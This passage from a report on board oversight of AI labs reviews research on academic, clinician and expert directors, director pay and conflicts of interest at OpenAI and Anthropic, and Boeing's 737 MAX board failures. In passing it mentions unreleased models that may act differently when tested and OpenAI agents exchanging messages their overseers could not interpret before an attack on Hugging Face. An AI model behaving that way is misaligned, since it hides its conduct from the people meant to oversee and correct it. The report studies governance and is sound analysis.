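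Another worry is that investors were reacting to the loss of political connections rather than academic skills. Shares in companies with high-ranking university officials on their boards did fall further when the rule came out. But about three quarters of the academics who resigned had no administrative position, and share prices fell about as much when they left as when the officials did. An earlier rule in the same campaign removed directors with government connections. Zhang (2019), in *Value of Politically Connected Independent Directors*, found that shares rose when those directors resigned, and that the companies' operating performance did not change. Share prices therefore don't fall every time the state removes a company's director.

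Some details support the idea that academics were checking on managers. Shares fell further when the chief executive also chaired the board, when there were fewer independent directors, and when the departing academic had no job outside the university. The fall was not much larger at companies with heavy research and development, where a professor's technical advice should have been worth more. Professors seem to have mattered most where nobody else was likely to object. SpaceX, where Elon Musk is both chair and chief executive, is such a company, but Musk could remove a professor who objected, which most Chinese chief executives presumably could not do on their own.

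These results are hard to apply to AI safety, partly because they come from China, where many companies appoint the minimum number of independent directors to satisfy a rule. They also rely on share prices, which measure what investors expect to earn. If a director at an AI lab regularly persuaded the board to delay dangerous models, investors might welcome that director's resignation. The share price would then rise, and the director would appear worthless by this study's measure.

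Li, Pang and Jing (2025) likewise found that professors on the boards of companies listed in China contributed to performance through both advice and monitoring. Professors with administrative posts did at least as well as the others, unlike in the United States. Because the two countries differ, none of these averages can be assumed to apply to professors in general.

*Business Professors in the Boardroom* (2021), another Chinese study, examines companies with a controlling shareholder, which most large AI labs now have. Business professors on these boards gave small shareholders better protection from the controlling shareholder and the managers. But the companies also invested less efficiently, which the researchers attributed to the professors' lack of industry experience. A lab's critics might accept this trade-off, since they care more about strict oversight than efficiency. However,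 the professors were protecting shareholders, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares.

### How much it costs an outsider to know anything

The study that bears most directly on AI labs covers outside directors in general rather than professors. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) examined when it helps to have more directors from outside the company. Like Coles and colleagues, they used American rules that forced some companies to add such directors while others already had enough, which removes much of the selection problem.

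The researchers then separated companies by how hard it was for an outsider to find out what was going on. They considered a company easier to understand if more stock market analysts followed it and if those analysts' profit forecasts were more accurate and closer to each other.

Duchin and colleagues found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that outsiders can easily learn about and worsened it at companies that are hard for outsiders to understand. Outside directors of a supermarket chain, for example, can soon judge its managers by looking at sales, prices and rivals' stores. At a small drug developer, everything depends on laboratory results that only a handful of employees understand. They explained that poorly informed directors can push a company "down unprofitable paths". An average across both kinds of company could hide both effects, which may be one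 reason why so many studies of independent directors find very little effect.

The improvement in workplace safety after the 2003 rule change fits this result, because injury records gave outside directors cheap information.

AI labs are among the companies that outsiders find hard to understand. An outsider can look up how many people use a chatbot, but not whether an unreleased model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Analysts now follow Anthropic because its shares trade publicly, and within a year or two they may forecast its profits well. The measure that Duchin and colleagues used would then class the company as easy to understand. That might be true of its finances, but the analysts would be no better able to tell a director what its next model can do. Before the attack on Hugging Face, even the OpenAI team that saw the agents leaving messages for one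 another did not understand what the messages meant.

If the finding carries over, a lab that adds outsiders and changes nothing else could end up making worse decisions. The new directors might delay a harmless model because its test results sound frightening, then approve a dangerous one because its summary was dull. Expertise reduces part of this problem, since an expert in machine learning would understand a test result faster than a retired bank chief would, but it helps much less with results that never reach the board.

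The finding may not apply to safety oversight, because Duchin and colleagues measured financial performance, and a board can be bad for profits but good for safety. Companies may have had few outside directors before the rules because outsiders were little use to them, in which case directors they were forced to add would look worse than ones they chose to add. A lab can also make it easier for outside directors to get information by letting outside testers report to them, and it can do this when it appoints a professor.

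### Doctors on hospital boards

Hospital boards are a closer comparison for safety oversight, because they oversee technical work that can kill people. In *Clinicians on the board*, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) examined English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run one or more hospitals each. They collected every director's qualifications from websites and annual reports, for a total of 240 observations between 2006 and 2009. A regulator rated each trust's quality of care from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent), using standards for safety, infection rates and waiting times, among other things.

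Trusts with more doctors on the board had better ratings. The table gives the predicted chance of each rating for an otherwise typical trust. The first row represents roughly one doctor on a board of twelve, and the second represents two on a board of eleven.

| Doctors' share of the board | 1 (weak) | 2 | 3 | 4 (excellent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3% | 4.4% | 18.7% | 54.1% | 22.8% |
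| 18.2% | 3.0% | 14.0% | 52.8% | 30.2% |

The regulator relied heavily on hospitals' assessments of themselves, so a board with more doctors might have scored higher only because it was better at filling in the forms. Veronesi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using death rates adjusted for the kinds of patients each trust treated. The same increase in doctors was associated with a ratio of actual to expected deaths about six points lower, where 100 means that as many patients died as expected. Death rates are harder to manipulate than self-assessments, though hospitals have some choice over how they record their patients' illnesses.

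Successful hospitals might also find it easier to recruit doctors as directors. The researchers tested this by comparing each year's ratings with the previous year's board. The link held, though with only 138 observations. They also tried instrumental variables, including the chief executive's professional background. This is a poor instrument because a doctor who runs the hospital already counts as a doctor on the board and could affect care in many other ways.

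In *Doctors in leadership roles*, Kirkpatrick, Altanlar and Veronesi (2023) studied the senior management teams of about 130 trusts, using 642 observations from 2013 to 2017. These teams include the board and the managers who report to it. Because every trust must have one medical director, they tested whether a second doctor made a difference. Trusts with more than one doctor had better scores from patients and fewer infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that spreads easily in hospitals. The difference on each measure would move an average trust up about 15 places in a ranking of 100.

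That is a substantial improvement if it is real. But only about one observation in six came from a trust with a single doctor on its board, which leaves a small group for comparison. The result for infections also failed one of the paper's statistical checks, which suggests that the method had not fully separated cause from effect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cited a review that called the evidence for doctors on boards "modest" and rated only two of 16 quantitative studies as good. *Corporate governance and cancer waiting times* also mentions a study of nonprofit hospitals in which clinicians on the board made no significant difference to what the hospitals did for society.

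The hospital results are still the best statistical evidence that people who understand the work make a board safer. They are weaker evidence for academics, because most of the clinicians were executives who worked in the hospital, knew its staff and could visit the wards. Veronesi and colleagues found no significant effect from the proportion of non-executive directors. Nurses made no clear difference either, though they know at least as much as doctors about what happens to patients at night. The researchers thought that doctors might help because other doctors listen to them. If so, directors need some standing among the staff as well as expertise.

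A head of safety with a board seat would be the closest equivalent at an AI lab to a clinician on a hospital board, closer than a visiting professor. OpenAI tried something similar in 2024, when it included five technical leaders on its first safety committee, but it replaced them with outsiders within four months. The hospital studies suggest that OpenAI lost some benefit by replacing them. However, a head of safety who reports to the chief executive is in a difficult position when the two disagree, as is a hospital's medical director.

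Doctors on boards can also cause problems by promoting their own specialities or protecting colleagues from criticism, according to research described by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. An AI researcher on a board could similarly defend an experiment that fascinates specialists but that everyone else considers reckless.

Hospital boards also have much better information than a lab's directors. They can count infections and deaths and compare their figures with those of other hospitals. *Overseeing oversight*, a survey of 334 board members at 95 English trusts, found that they combined such numbers with ward visits and patients' stories. It also found that about 62% of boards had three or fewer members with a clinical background. Even with good data, boards may not focus on quality. Jha and Epstein's *Hospital Governance And The Quality Of Care* (2010), a survey of the chairs of American nonprofit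 hospital boards, found that fewer than half put quality of care among the board's top two priorities.

### Experts who wanted more risk

The clearest warning about relying on expert directors comes from banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. These directors presumably understood mortgage securities better than their colleagues on the board. They seem to have understood the risks and favored taking them, perhaps because shareholders had profited from them for years.

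Selection may explain some of this, since a bank that planned to take more risks had good reason to recruit directors who understood complicated trades. That explanation offers little reassurance about AI labs, because a lab that wants to move fast can recruit a brilliant computer scientist who wants the same thing. Of the four conditions of oversight, the bank directors probably met the second, understanding, but not the third, willingness to act.

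*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) measured the strength of banks' risk management with an index that included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. The risk officer may not have caused the difference, since a cautious bank may have both hired a powerful risk officer and made safer loans. But together with the study of expert directors, this result suggests that a lab would do better to strengthen the staff who monitor risk every day than to add another specialist director who attends a few meetings a year.

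Specialists can also be too friendly to the companies they oversee. Cho and colleagues recount a study of stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had previously covered. These directors knew the companies well, yet the companies manipulated their reported earnings more after they joined. An AI researcher who has spent years praising a lab's work in public might be a similar kind of director.

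Directors who are willing to oppose management don't always protect the public either. Activist investors buy shares in a company and press it to change, sometimes by getting their own nominees onto its board. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Activist board members can be a boon for shareholders*, companies with such directors often do well for shareholders, but reports of harm to other people increase. These directors are independent of the chief executive but loyal to investors who want results soon, so at an AI lab they would probably push for faster model releases.

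Few researchers have studied decisions that resemble holding back a model. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) comes close. It found that medical product companies with women on the board recalled products with serious defects sooner. A recall is expensive and embarrassing, and managers can usually find a reason to wait for more data, so the choice is much like the one a lab faces when it learns of a flaw in a released model. The companies that appointed women may have been more careful to begin with, and the result doesn't concern directors' technical knowledge. It suggests that who sits on a board can affect how quickly it acts, even when all its members have the same information.

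### What the board already has

Most of the American evidence on professors concerns a single professor on a board of about ten. In Cho and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the boards with a professor had more than one. The OpenAI Foundation's board also has only one serving academic, Kolter. One person can raise a question, but the others can easily move on. The English hospital results concern a second doctor, who can support the first.

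A mix of occupations on a board may matter as much as expertise. Cho and colleagues cite research in which boards with a wider mix had better financial performance. The link was 50% stronger than for a mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups. This is the most direct support for combining executives, investors and academics, but it again concerns profits, and the link may arise because profitable companies have a wider choice of directors.

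*Rookie Directors and Board Efficacy*, discussed in a 2026 article published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, examines directors with less than three years' experience on boards. Their share of S&P 1500 directors rose from 9% in 2007 to 26% in 2022. The paper concludes that whether appointing one helps depends on what the board already has and which of its jobs needs strengthening, so inexperience alone is not enough to judge an appointment.

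Most AI safety researchers would be rookies by this definition. As far as anyone knows, Helen Toner and Christiano were rookies when they joined OpenAI's board. The small board Toner joined needed experience in handling a chief executive more than it needed policy expertise. The board Christiano joined had plenty of experience but only one other person who could critically evaluate a safety test. Anthropic's board has never had an outside director who could do so.

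## Directors' shares, pay and outside interests

A director can understand a frightening test result and still vote to release the model, most obviously for money. People who want academics on lab boards often count the lack of a shareholding as an advantage, and Anthropic bars its trustees from having any financial stake. But directors can also have fees, investment funds, customers and companies of their own, so owning no shares in the lab may not make someone a better judge of safety.

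### A rule for one director's vote

Imagine a director who thinks only of their own interests. Releasing a model would bring them a gain, b. There is a chance, p, that the model does serious harm, which would cost them an amount c in lawsuits, lost work and damaged reputation. They approve the release if

b > p × c

so the highest risk they will accept is b divided by c. The figures that follow are illustrative. If the release would raise the share price by 10% and the director holds $2 million of shares, b is $200,000. If c is $2 million, the director accepts up to a 10% chance of harm. A director with a tenth as many shares has a b of $20,000 and stops at 1%. With no shares, b is zero, and the director turns down every model that carries any risk at all.

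No real model is free of risk, so the director without shares would never release anything. Suppose a model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits but could cause harm costing the public $100 billion. Release is then worthwhile for the public only if the probability of harm is below about 1%. The director with $200,000 of shares happens to apply that limit, while the one without shares would block even a model with a 0.1% risk, which the public would be better off having. Taking away a director's shares removes one bias towards release but gives the director no reason to weigh the public's gains and losses, since neither b nor c includes them.

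The rule so far treats c as fixed, but a director who owns shares would also lose money if a disaster lowered the share price. The last column below assumes that the disaster halves the share price and costs the director $1 million in other ways.

| Shares held | Gain from a 10% rise | Highest risk accepted if harm costs $2 million | Highest risk accepted if harm costs $1 million plus half the shares' value |
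| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | Any | 20% |
| $2 million | $200,000 | 10% | 10% |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | 1% | 1.8% |
| None | $0 | 0% | 0% |

Under the simple rule, a founder with $20 billion would approve a model that was certain to cause harm. Once the founder's own shares can fall, the highest chance of harm the founder would accept drops to 20%, because the possible loss is five times the possible gain and the extra $1 million hardly matters to someone so rich. Shares therefore give their owner a reason to fear a disaster, but only if it hurts the company. If a model helps a gang break into a hospital's network and nobody traces the attack to the lab, the attack doesn't affect the share price.

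Directors without shares do approve models, so they must have other reasons. Some are good, such as believing the model will help people. Others, such as wanting to keep a well-paid seat, are also part of b.

### Paying audit committees in shares

The closest evidence on share-based pay comes from audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. American law puts them in charge of hiring and supervising the outside auditor. The auditor may not own shares in the company, but many people think it is good for committee members to own some.

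*Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) tested the effect of share-linked pay in an economic experiment. Participants acted as audit committee members and chose between more and less biased financial reporting. One group received pay with no link to shares, a second had bonuses tied to the wealth of current shareholders, and a third had bonuses tied to the wealth of future shareholders. Current shareholders prefer flattering reports, which let them sell at a high price, while future shareholders prefer gloomy ones, which let them buy at a low price.

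Participants favoured whichever shareholders their bonus depended on, at the expense of the others. Those without share-like bonuses were the most objective. Because the bias changed direction with the bonus, general optimism about the company can't explain it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of cause than any comparison of existing boards, but its participants had little at stake beyond the bonus. A real director who approves false accounts risks a lawsuit and a ruined reputation. The experiment also concerned fairness between two groups of shareholders, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people who own no shares.

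A lab that wanted to pay directors in shares without encouraging haste might bar them from selling for five or ten years, so that they shared the interests of future shareholders. Archambeault and colleagues (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, give some reason to doubt that a longer wait is enough. They compared 153 companies that had to correct published accounts because of error or fraud with 153 similar companies that did not. Both short-term and long-term stock options for audit committee members were associated with more corrections. The researchers had expected this of short-term options, but they had expected long-term options to make corrections less likely.

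Companies that pay in options may differ from others in ways that matching did not remove. Young, fast-growing companies, for example, often have weak accounting systems and little cash to pay directors. A correction can also mean that the committee was careful enough to find a mistake. Lynch and Williams (2012), in *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?*, avoided this second problem by studying earnings management, the adjustments that managers use to make profits look better. They too found more of it where audit committee members received options.

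Options may be worse than shares for this purpose. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so its holder gains when the share price rises but need not buy when it falls. In the table's example, a director with options on $2 million of shares still gains $200,000 from a 10% rise, but if the share price halves, the director loses only what the options were worth, usually much less than $1 million. Because the possible loss is smaller, the highest risk the director accepts moves from 10% towards 20%.

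### Why shares might help

Defenders of share-based pay worry about directors who barely prepare for meetings. *Equity-Based Compensation and the Effectiveness of Audit Committees* gives two arguments for paying directors in shares. Doing so could encourage them to monitor managers better and could help companies recruit talented people with accounting expertise. The recruitment argument applies strongly to AI labs because AI safety researchers can earn a great deal as employees. A lab that offers outside directors neither shares nor much cash will mostly attract people who are already rich or unusually committed.

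The evidence for the first argument also shows a possible drawback of paying directors in stock. MIT Sloan's *The Trouble With Stock Compensation* describes research on more than 1,100 American public companies between 1998 and 2006. Companies that paid their outside directors more in stock did better financially in later years, but behaved less responsibly towards society and the environment. The research cannot rule out that ambitious companies choose both stock pay and aggressive policies, but together the results suggest that directors with shares attend to what moves the share price. At a lab, such directors might be quicker to question a wasteful data centre and slower to question a profitable model whose risks fall on other people.

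Owning shares doesn't determine how a director votes. Ilya Sutskever held equity in OpenAI when he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. A lab can also pay directors for their time without tying their pay to its share price. Axon paid its ethics board members a fixed sum for each full meeting they attended, and they were better informed than most.

### Professors with a second salary

Academic directors can have these interests too. A 2015 study in the medical journal *The BMJ* by Anderson and colleagues examined the boards of publicly traded American healthcare companies. Of 442 companies, 180 (41%) had at least one director with an academic affiliation, according to Modest (2015), in *Academic Conflicts of Interest*. Anderson and colleagues found 279 such directors, who received a median of $193,000 a year for board service and held a median of about 50,000 shares.

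Of the 279 directors, 121 were professors, 73 were leaders of universities and hospitals, and 85 were trustees of academic institutions. Not all of the trustees were academics in the usual sense, as trustees often have careers in business. The study recorded what directors earned but not how they voted, so it can't show that the money changed any decision.

Dunn reported in BioPharma Dive that the dean of Yale's medical school sat on the board of the drug company AbbVie, which paid him $335,929, and that he held AbbVie shares worth about $4.3 million. A 10% rise in the share price would have brought him about $430,000, more than twice the gain of the $2 million shareholder in the table. He would count as both an independent director and an academic one. However, seven of the 19 drug companies Dunn examined had no current leader of a healthcare nonprofit on their boards.

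A fee can matter even when a director owns no shares. Suppose a professor receives $193,000 a year and believes that voting against a release would raise the chance of losing the seat from 25% to 50%. The vote then has an expected cost of about $48,000 for each year the professor would otherwise have stayed. A professor who expected to stay for four years would expect to lose about as much as the $2 million shareholder, though tenure would make the loss easier to bear.

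A lab could reduce this pressure by giving academic directors a fixed term and paying the whole fee even if the board removes them early. It would then pay some directors it regretted appointing, but that is a modest cost if these directors are meant to be hard to remove.

### Founders with billions at stake

Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's seven founders, have the largest known financial interests on its board. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, analysed the company's registration statement shortly before its shares went on sale. Each founder held between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion to $30 billion if investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At those valuations, a 1% rise in the share price would make each founder at least $210 million richer.

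The Amodeis' salaries are tiny by comparison. Each received $654,167 in 2025, and each salary rose to $1.4 million a year in July 2026. Anthropic also gave each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units in 2026. The restricted units become shares over several years, but only while the recipient still works at Anthropic. Gerut valued each person's grants at about $505 million if the company reached $2 trillion. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, he would therefore lose less than 2% of what he already had.

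The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares aren't legally binding, and the table suggests that keeping the pledges would do little to change the founders' incentives. A founder whose fortune fell from $20 billion to $4 billion would gain a fifth as much from a release and lose about a fifth as much from a disaster, so the highest acceptable risk would stay at about 20%. But people who intend to give away most of a fortune may not care about the next billion as this rule assumes, and that attitude may be a better guide to their motives than the arithmetic.

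Anthropic says it pays each founder the same, and together the founders control the votes for three of the board's seats. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that such equal treatment is unusual. Equal pay probably prevents some quarrels. It also means that no founder has a much smaller stake than the rest, and a founder who did would have less money to lose by arguing for a long delay.

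Elon Musk's incentives at SpaceX look more like options. In the months before its June 2026 share offering, the company granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. He receives them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and, depending on the award, establishes a human colony on Mars or puts data centres in space. Gerut estimated they could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. They reward a rise in the share price past a certain point, with no matching penalty if it falls. Musk could still lose money on his existing shares, but the awards make a gamble more attractive.

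Anthropic's outside directors can have interests that would not appear in a list of their shareholdings. Partners in venture firms usually take a cut of their funds' profits, so Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital could gain from a higher Anthropic share price without personally owning any shares.

### OpenAI's directors and their other companies

Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, which by the usual test made him a disinterested director. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, he has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company from which OpenAI has discussed buying power.

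Several other directors have ties to OpenAI's suppliers, partners or customers.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Shares in Helion and Cerebras, among others | Helion may sell it power; Cerebras has a $20 billion contract with it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras | The same contract |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra | Sierra is one of its "Frontier Partners" |
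| David Vélez | Runs Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY | Customer |
| Zico Kolter | Co-founded Gray Swan AI | Gray Swan has tested at least one of its models |

The Cerebras contract came roughly two months after OpenAI reached its agreement with California. The report card calls such deals self-dealing, but its evidence doesn't establish that. A contract with a director's company can still be the best one available, and the report card doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid. It does report that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to examine Altman's dealings.

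D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras bears most directly on safety, because he has served on the safety committee. Cerebras makes AI chips, and its business depends on labs wanting as much computing power as they can get. If the committee asked for a long pause in training, OpenAI might need fewer of its chips. The size of his stake would matter a lot, since a holding worth $50,000 would hardly affect anyone in his position.

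The customers' interests are more mixed. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI considers Vélez's and Vince's companies important enough to feature on its website. A bank that uses OpenAI's models might want the next one soon, but it would also suffer if that model leaked its clients' data or helped someone break into its systems. A bank chief may therefore be more cautious about hacking than an investor. Taylor's interests are less balanced because Sierra sells AI agents to other businesses, and better models improve its product.

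Even a director with none of these interests has the Foundation's wealth to think about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. A delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would have cost the charity about $1.7 billion on paper, which is roughly 40 years of grants at that rate. A director could sincerely say this takes money from the sick, but the charity spends so little of its wealth that it would not have to cancel any grants.

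American charities must list their directors' pay in an annual tax return, including pay from companies the charities control. The return doesn't require a full list of the shares directors own in other companies, though for OpenAI's directors those shares may matter more than any fee.

### Kolter's company

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells tools to protect them. In January 2025 OpenAI let people on Gray Swan's testing site try to get dangerous instructions out of o3-mini, a model it was about to release. It is unclear whether OpenAI paid for this.

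Gray Swan's business mostly gives Kolter a reason to take safety seriously. Companies like his get more work when labs do more testing, and a disaster that outside testers could have caught would strengthen the case for hiring them. But this interest could also distort his judgement, since he might ask for more of the kind of testing that Gray Swan sells and overlook dangers that such testing can't detect. Gray Swan also needs labs to keep giving it access, which is awkward for Kolter because he may have to tell the largest of them to stop.

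Having such a company was not reason enough for OpenAI to choose someone else. People who can find flaws in frontier models are scarce, and many of them work for labs, advise them or sell to them. A rule that excluded them all would leave the committee with members who had no conflicts of interest to disclose but little idea what to ask.

### What independence and recusal can cover

OpenAI's agreements with the two states include rules to address these conflicts. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on three committees: audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. The company must also have strong policies on conflicts of interest. But the board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and explain its standard. That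 seems a modest request, since without the answers outsiders can't tell whether running a company that buys from OpenAI, or owning shares in one that sells to it, counts against a director's independence.

Anthropic relies more on the trust, which it describes as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". This standard is stricter than OpenAI's because it doesn't depend on the board's opinion of its own members. But it applies only to the trustees. The directors they elect may have a financial stake, and those directors vote on the model.

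The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, where the director leaves while the others decide. This works well for a contract such as buying chips from Cerebras, because Altman and D'Angelo could sit out the vote and the remaining directors could compare the price with other suppliers' offers. Recusal works much less well for safety decisions, because delaying a model affects almost everything OpenAI buys and sells. If every director with an interest in OpenAI's suppliers, partners or customers had to recuse themselves, Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez and Vince would miss most of the important votes.

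Kolter's case is narrower but more awkward. If the committee reviewed a model that Gray Swan had tested, he would have good reason to step aside while the others judged how reliable the tests were. Until September 2026, that would have left no member who could easily do so. Christiano could now lead that part of the discussion.

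## Inquiries, court cases and safety panels in other industries

In March 2018 Boeing nominated 13 people for its board. It counted 12 of them as independent, and one was a professor. Within a year two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people. After accidents like these, judges and investigators can obtain emails, board papers and test results, and compare what the directors heard with what the engineers knew. Nobody has published a comparable account of a safety failure at an AI lab. Inquiries can't show how often a given kind of board fails, because people rarely investigate a board unless something has gone wrong. They are better at showing where in a company a warning stopped being passed on.

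### What Boeing's directors heard

Boeing's *2018 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2018) lists nine of the board nominees as current or former chief executives of global public companies and four as having in-depth aerospace expertise. David Calhoun had led General Electric's aircraft engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral with engineering experience. Susan Schwab, a public policy professor at the University of Maryland and former US trade representative, sat on the audit committee, which handled risk. The board was close to the mix of executives, investors, outside business figures and academics that some people want for AI labs.

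*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) gives a detailed account of what these directors heard. In this ruling, Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, let Boeing's shareholders sue the directors. At that stage a judge must accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true, and the case settled before the allegations could be tested at trial. But the shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of Boeing's documents, and Zurn found that the exhibits Boeing's side submitted supported the shareholders' account.

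None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee concentrated on financial risks and never discussed the safety of the MAX while Boeing was developing it. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors. Three people who were there when the directors approved the MAX in August 2011 said nobody asked whether it was safe to put larger engines on an old design.

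The larger engines tended to tilt the plane's nose up in flight. To counter this, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor, so a single false reading could make it push the plane towards the ground repeatedly. Boeing's analysts found that this could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed that pilots would need only four. In 2013, engineers had proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In the summer of 2018, an engineer who helped run the MAX factory told a superior of being "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but neither that concern nor this information about MCAS reached the board.

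On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. In a half-page email, he told them the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. Around the same time the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed it, and Boeing agreed in its own assessment.

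The directors held their first call about the crash after 25 days, and attendance was optional. In February they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. About two weeks later a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

Muilenburg told the board very little, but this was only part of the failure. By mid-November, newspapers had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and at least one director, Arthur Collins, had sent Muilenburg a summary of the coverage. Muilenburg called the reporting false, and the records contain no sign that the directors pressed him further. In terms of the four conditions of oversight, the board learned of the problem from the press but either did not understand it or was unwilling to act.

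Collins is also an example of how little a director's experience can achieve without a routine for using it. He had been chief executive of Medtronic, a medical device maker whose board began every meeting with product quality and safety, before finances. He had sat on Boeing's board since 2007. On 15 March 2019, five days after the second crash, he recommended devoting a Boeing board meeting to quality and safety, and took care to say that the board had not lost confidence in management.

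### The duty to monitor central risks

Delaware's courts have held since a 1996 case called *Caremark* that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. Directors can break this duty either by never setting up a system for reporting problems to them, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its reports. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even serious carelessness is not enough. Judges often call this one of the hardest claims in company law to win.

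In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied the duty to an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for such a company, so its directors had to try to set up their own way of monitoring it rather than leave it to the managers. Zurn held that airplane safety was equally central to Boeing. Directors may design whatever system suits their business, but Boeing's board had no safety committee, no regular time to discuss safety and no rule that managers must report on it. Zurn also rejected the argument that the directors had done enough by following the FAA's certification of the plane, since a company can satisfy its regulator while its directors know nothing about the risk.

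The duty has limits. Directors owe it to the company, and Boeing's shareholders were suing over the billions of dollars the company had lost. Shareholders would have much less to sue over if a disaster killed many people but cost the company little. The duty also requires only an effort, so a poor system can satisfy it.

### A safety committee and a missing door

In April 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's directors set up a temporary committee under Giambastiani to examine how the company designed and built its planes. He was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and a new internal safety organisation gave employees their first way to get complaints to the board.

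The lawsuit ended in a settlement that required further changes. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the shareholders, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' safety concerns. Carrier Management reported that Boeing had to add, within a year, a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. At least three directors had to have such a background, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

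On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at nearly 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the panel for a repair and had not put them back. Nobody recorded the work, so it was not inspected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of parts removal. The NTSB's chair said the weaknesses should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

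Boeing's reformed board oversaw safety much more closely than the old one. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) reviewed the information the directors had received (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The full board had discussed safety at every meeting. The safety committee consisted of independent directors with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety, and it met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its members read regular reports on defective parts from suppliers, lost tools, inexperienced workers and retaliation against staff who raised concerns.

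The directors also heard about a problem close to the one that caused the accident. Workers were certifying manufacturing steps as complete when they had not followed the rules. Boeing called this a stamping problem. In 2022 managers told the directors about new training and simpler instructions. In 2023 they reported that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. A director who knew manufacturing had good reason to ask why, and perhaps to demand slower production until the problem eased. But it was one of many issues in the reports, each with a plan for fixing it. Apparently, expert directors can receive plenty of accurate information and still not see which part matters.

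The reform improved the board's response. The safety committee met within a day of the accident, and some of its members were due to inspect the factory within two weeks. The reform may also have prevented other accidents, though the public would not know about them. But the FAA, not the board, limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month.

Zurn dismissed the second lawsuit in August 2026. The directors had a working system, and the reports they received were routine warnings that came with managers' plans for dealing with them. Many concerned business risks, such as hiring and delays, rather than violations of the law, and directors may weigh business risks as they see fit. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a commentary from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the ruling takes a narrower view of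 when such claims can survive than courts had taken in other recent cases.

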